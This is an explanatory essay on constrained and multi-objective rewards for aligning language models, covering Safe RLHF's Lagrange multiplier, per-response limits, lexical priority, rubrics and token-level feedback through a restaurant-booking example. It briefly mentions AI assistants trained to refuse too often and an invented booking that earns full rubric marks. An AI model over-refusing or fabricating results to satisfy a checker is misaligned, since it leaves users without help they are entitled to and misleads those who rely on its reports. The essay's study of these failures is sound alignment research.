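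Even with the right dimensions, vector rewards can't express every goal. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) studies agents that get several rewards at each step. In this setup, a policy is acceptable if its expected total for each reward reaches a threshold.

Suppose an agent books dinner on two nights, one booking at a time, and the user wants the trattoria once and the bistro once, in either order. If each booking gets a single reward and both orders get the highest possible total, then two nights at the same restaurant get that total too. Two rewards per booking can rule those plans out. Each trattoria booking earns (1, −1), each bistro booking earns (0, 0), and a plan passes if its first total is at least 1 and its second is at least −1. Only plans with exactly one night at the trattoria pass.

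Now suppose the user wants the same restaurant on both nights and doesn't mind which. Tossing a coin each night is unacceptable because half the time it leads to two different restaurants. But it books each restaurant half the time on each night, as does an equal mixture of the two acceptable plans. Its expected rewards are therefore halfway between those of the two plans, so it passes any threshold that both plans pass. Miura proves more generally that suitable rewards and thresholds exist if and only if no unacceptable policy has the same expected pattern of visits and actions as some mixture of acceptable ones.

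Giving each booking more rewards doesn't help here, but scoring the finished plan does. If a plan gets 1 when the restaurants match and 0 when they don't, both acceptable plans score 1 and the coin toss averages 0.5.

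## Constraints, priorities and written criteria

A user who insists on the same restaurant both nights won't accept two different ones because the food is better. This requirement is a constraint, a condition that a response must meet whatever its other merits. If a budget of $40 a head is a constraint, $45 is too much, and $20 and $39 are equally acceptable. A weighted sum instead lets good enough food make up for a bill of $45, and it always gives more credit for a bill of $20 than for one of $39.

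### From a limit to a multiplier

Suppose an assistant can answer a request for dinner in two ways. The quick reply names an exciting restaurant without checking for allergens, and the careful reply names a duller one that it has checked. Their helpfulness scores r are 3 and 2. A second number, the cost c, is 1 for the quick reply and 0 for the careful one. The developer wants the most helpful assistant whose average cost is at most 0.05:

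maximise average r − β × drift, subject to average c ≤ 0.05

The standard method puts a price λ on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

average r − λ × (average c − 0.05) − β × drift

The term 0.05λ is the same whatever the assistant writes, so it can be dropped. Each response then has the score r − λc.

If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the ideal assistant writes the quick reply 73% of the time when λ is 0, and 12% when λ is 3. At 3.94 the share is 5%. At 6 it is 0.7%, and the assistant is less helpful than the limit allows. The right λ depends on the starting model, so it doesn't measure how bad an allergic reaction is. If that model wrote the quick reply only 10% of the time, a λ of 1.75 would be enough.

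Nobody has to know λ in advance, because training can raise it while the average cost is over the limit and lower it afterwards. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to language models. Their update rule is

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

With λ at 1, α at 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.05.

A limit also needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't provide. Annotators therefore labelled each answer safe or harmful as well as comparing answers. Training pushed the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

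After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the first round, which adjusted the weight on harm during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight. Some other fixed weight might still work, since they tried nothing between 2 and 5. But a weight that suits a model when half its answers are harmful may well be wrong for the same model later in training.

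The method has changed little since. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also take images as input. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the version with several limits, which has one multiplier for each limit and fixed weights for the remaining objectives, and still adds everything into one reward.

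### One score again, with a limit attached

Once λ stops changing, r − λc is one number per response, and a developer who knew λ could have used that score from the start. The limit is still useful for choosing λ, because people can discuss whether 5% is acceptable, but few people have an opinion on whether λ should be 3.94. If the starting model changes, the developer can keep the limit and recalculate λ.

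The recalculation can be quick. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged, generate several replies and send the one with the highest r − λc. They prove that the ideal assistant's average cost never rises as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the right value. For a small Llama model, it was 0.6. At lower values the average cost exceeded the limit, and higher values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, still achieved the best balance in their tests.

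When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, changing λ made almost no difference. Its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for two separately trained models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into general quality. λ may also matter less than the trained models suggest.

A limit can also require a mix of replies that no fixed score ranks above all other mixes, as with the user who wanted at least half of the suggestions to be vegetarian. Without the drift penalty, the best assistant under the 5% limit writes the quick reply exactly 5% of the time. But the multiplier settles at 1, where both replies score 2, so every mix of the two has the same average score.

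Finally, a model can fail a limit, whereas a score alone always ranks some response first, even if all of them are unacceptable. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model under a deliberately pessimistic limit and then test it on prompts set aside from training. If 5 of 100 test replies have a cost of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.05, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.086. The model therefore fails a limit of 0.05, and the procedure returns "No Solution Found".

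However, the cost model learns only from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary. Passing the test shows that its average score is probably low, but many responses could still be harmful.

### Average limits and individual ones

A limit of 0.05 on average harm allows 5 harmful responses in every 100. It also allows all the harm to fall on the same people. If 5% of users have a severe allergy and the quick reply harms only them, an assistant can send that reply to everyone and stay within the limit.

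A limit on average cost is even weaker when costs can be negative, because a very cautious answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two responses have costs of −10 and 5, which average −2.5. They also started one experiment from a model that met the average limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit to cover every response, but switched to an average because they found the stricter version hard to guarantee.

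Peng and colleagues return to limiting each response individually, using the score r − λ × max(c, 0). Safe responses no longer earn credit for being extra safe, and λ keeps rising, up to a cap, as long as any response is unsafe.

| Starting model | Training | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca 7B | individual limits | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
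| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | individual limits | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

GPT-4's judgments are better evidence than the cost model's, because the cost model also guided the training. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of the responses unsafe, so the method doesn't enforce its limit on every response. Under the drift penalty, no finite λ can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. But a limit on each response doesn't require a vector score, since r − λ × max(c, 0) is a single number.

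*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own multiplier, so that a rare or difficult prompt can get a large one. In one task, a model had to choose between answering, asking a follow-up question, reporting a missing tool and calling a tool. The limits required the right choice to be probable enough on every example, not just on average. Where a limit is too strict, the method relaxes it and adds a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. In three small tasks, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. However, a new user's prompt has no multiplier, so compliance depends on how well the trained model generalises.

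An average also hides how severe the rare failures are. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort a model's responses from least to most harmful and compare them, rank by rank, with those of a reference model. Their models were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

The condition they train on is weaker than that comparison suggests. It adds up the new model's improvements at the ranks where it does better and ignores the ranks where it does worse. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 1 on every response, and the new model has a cost of 0 on 99% of responses and 50 on the rest. The new model gets almost the full credit of 1 per response, although its worst responses have 50 times the cost. They also propose giving the worst ranks more weight, which makes it harder for such a model to score well.

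### Lexical priority

If a limit allows both a 1% and a 4% risk of an allergic reaction, a restaurant with the lower risk is no better than one with the higher. Lexical priority always ranks the restaurant with the lower risk first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives conditions under which preferences have this lexical form. It keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, but requires continuity only among safe outcomes. It also adds the Safety First axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble.

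These conditions hold exactly when each outcome can be assigned a pair of numbers, (0, u) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility u and (−1, 0) for the unsafe one. A plan with a 1% chance of the unsafe outcome and a utility of 8 otherwise averages (−0.01, 7.92). One with a 2% chance and a utility of 10 otherwise averages (−0.02, 9.8). The 1% plan ranks higher because −0.01 is greater than −0.02, and the second number would matter only if the first numbers were tied.

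For an agent that acts step by step, the paper also assumes that past events don't change preferences about the future. The reward for a step is then multiplied by the chance that everything afterwards stays safe. If that chance is 90%, a reward of 2 adds 1.8 to the second number.

Four dinner plans show how limits, penalties and priorities differ.

| Plan | Risk of a reaction | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
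| A | 0% | 4 |
| B | 1% | 7 |
| C | 4% | 7.5 |
| D | 10% | 10 |

Plan A is best under lexical priority, and plan B is best under a penalty of 1 point per percentage point of risk. Under a 5% risk limit, C is best if the assistant has to settle on one plan, although no fixed penalty would rank it first. If the assistant can vary its choice and the limit applies only to average risk, mixing B and D is better than C, so the best policy under an average limit may have to randomise. Under lexical priority in a finite environment with discounting, some best policy always takes one definite action in each situation.

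Lexical priority also has a practical weakness. Two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so if safety ranks first, enjoyment would almost never affect the choice, and the rule might favor skipping dinner because that is safest. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that such strict priorities suit only objectives that people won't trade off at all, which may be uncommon in practice.

### Large weights and noisy estimates

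On a finite set of options, a single number can give the same ranking as lexical priority, as 10 × safety + comfort did. This works if the weight on safety is greater than the range of comfort scores divided by the smallest nonzero difference in safety scores.

The formula assumes that the safety points are correct. Suppose two restaurants are equally safe and have comfort ratings of 9 and 2, but the model's safety estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The more comfortable restaurant should lead by 7, but the formula multiplies the safety errors by 10, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 14. As a result, the more comfortable restaurant wins only 69% of the time. With a weight of 1,000, errors in the safety estimates make the choice almost a coin toss.

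Penalties can require weights of this size. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds the limit. The paper proves that a large enough weight on this penalty keeps the excess small. If helpfulness ranges from 0 to 10 and the excess may be at most 0.01, a weight of 1,000 is enough. In practice, the researchers use a moderate weight, for which the proof gives a much weaker guarantee.

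Pandit and colleagues also found systematic errors in the Safe RLHF cost model. A novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and was told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and to call a locksmith. The cost model rated this harmless reply 0.80, or unsafe, apparently because of its keywords. Giving that cost more weight would teach an assistant to avoid those keywords.

They blame the comparisons. Five responses to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe response below another can make it score that response as unsafe. Their own cost model is trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. Dai and colleagues had also tried a safety classifier, and found it much less effective for training than a model that also learned from comparisons. The two groups used different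 data and different penalties, so their results don't show which approach is better.

### Checklists and rubrics

Written criteria can describe what the user wanted, which a limit on harm doesn't do. A checklist for the dinner might include whether the table seats six, whether it is for Friday and whether there is a plan for rain. A person or another model checks a reply against the checklist or a weighted rubric, and the results usually become one number before training.

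Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for six seats, 3 for the right day (Friday), 2 for a rain plan, 1 for politeness and 1 for brevity. A polite, short reply with a rain plan and a table for four on Friday gets 7 points. An impolite, long reply with a table for six on Friday and no rain plan gets 6. Adding the points lets the rain plan, politeness and brevity make up for too few seats, even though six seats were required. A developer can prevent this by giving 0 to any reply that misses an essential item, which makes the item a constraint but still produces one score.

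Neither version catches what the list leaves out. Reply D, the invented booking, gets full marks unless some item asks whether the booking exists.

Dai and colleagues' annotators considered 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. This strict rule makes false alarms more likely. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, independently of the others, 13% of harmless answers would be labelled unsafe. But asking about helpfulness and safety separately did help annotators agree. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when asked for one overall preference.

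Researchers can also deliberately leave the user's intention out of their criteria. Pandit and colleagues labelled a response unsafe if it contained anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user's purpose. The same answer to the same question therefore gets the same label whether a locksmith or a burglar asked it. This makes labelling simpler and more consistent.

### Feedback in words

Words can contain more information than a single number, but the optimiser needs numbers. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model to write text. It learned to turn a rejected response into the one annotators had preferred, and to repeat a preferred response unchanged.

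During training, a program compares the assistant's reply with the reward model's version. Each token gets +1 until the two first differ. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 if it would have written the same. This converts the reward model's words into numbers before the assistant learns from them, with one number per token instead of one per reply.

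Zhou and colleagues also trained on the sum of the token scores, which shows what is lost by summing them. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Win rates are against the starting model, with GPT-4 as judge, and the starting model's helpfulness score was −2.65.

| Training signal | Safety win rate | Helpfulness score | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward model | 60% | −12.23 | 54% |
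| text feedback, summed per reply | 64% | −8.22 | 78% |
| text feedback, one score per token | 81% | −4.03 | 81% |

When the token scores were summed, most of the gain remained for dialogue summaries, but most of it was lost for safety. Training with the ordinary reward model had made the assistant refuse too often, and the token scores apparently helped it keep the useful parts of an answer. The reported spreads around the win rates are 15 to 25 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

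The reward model produces a corrected reply without explaining the corrections. It learned from the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, so it received no more information about what users intended. Matching words by position can also penalise a good reply that expresses the same meaning in different words.

### The dinner, with rules

The criterion "outside if it is dry" is easy to write, and a checker that receives the forecast can apply it. A limit of 5% on wet terrace bookings also works, but it still lets some guests get rained on. If staying dry has lexical priority over sitting outside, even a 1% chance of rain sends everyone indoors. None of these rules covers wildfire smoke, so a smoky terrace on a dry evening still meets the written criterion.

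For the six guests, a developer could require that everyone's satisfaction be at least 0.4, which stops a majority from sacrificing one person. This assumes that 0.4 means the same for each guest. Lexical priority among the guests would let the first one choose and the others only break ties, which is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. Priority makes more sense between a company and a user, where the company's legal duties might come before the user's wishes, but someone still has to decide which duties qualify.

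Limits help most when the intention is partly unknown. If there is a 10% chance that the user has an unmentioned peanut allergy, a 5% limit on the risk of a reaction rules out the satay restaurant. This breaks the earlier tie and leaves the assistant to choose the pizzeria or ask about allergies. But if the assistant underestimates the chance at 4%, the limit allows the satay restaurant. The written rule "ask about allergies before booking" needs no probability, but it makes the assistant ask everyone. If safety had lexical priority, the assistant would keep asking questions as long as another one could reduce the risk at all.

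Written criteria are the easiest to revise. When the user moves the dinner to Saturday, one line of the list changes, and a checker that reads the new list needs no retraining. A multiplier set for a whole training run can't account for one user's change of plan. But a list doesn't settle whether a person's earlier or later instructions have authority. Alice's rule against unhealthy food and her later order to ignore it are both clear, so wording them more precisely wouldn't resolve the conflict.

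### When rules conflict

Rules can conflict. If no restaurant seats six people outside for under $40 a head, the assistant has to give up something. One objection is that rules therefore need a ranking too, and a complete ranking brings back the single score. Hounie and colleagues' relaxation would need a common unit to compare violations. Suppose one restaurant is $10 over budget and another is 1 kilometre too far away. Squaring the excess gives 100 and 1, so the distant restaurant wins. If distance is measured in metres, its squared excess is 1,000,000 and the expensive restaurant wins. Choosing the unit therefore amounts to choosing a weight. A strict order of rules needs no common unit, but then going one dollar over budget can count for more than breaking every lower-ranked rule.

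The objection is weaker when the rules are compatible. If ten restaurants meet every rule, the order of the rules doesn't change which ten qualify. A score is still needed to choose among them, but a mistake in the score can't lead to a restaurant that breaks a rule. The developer also needs to rank only the rules that conflict, which is far less work than ranking every possible reply.

In a conversation, the assistant can also tell the user that no terrace is available under $40 and ask what to change, which lets the user resolve the conflict, as with other unsettled choices.
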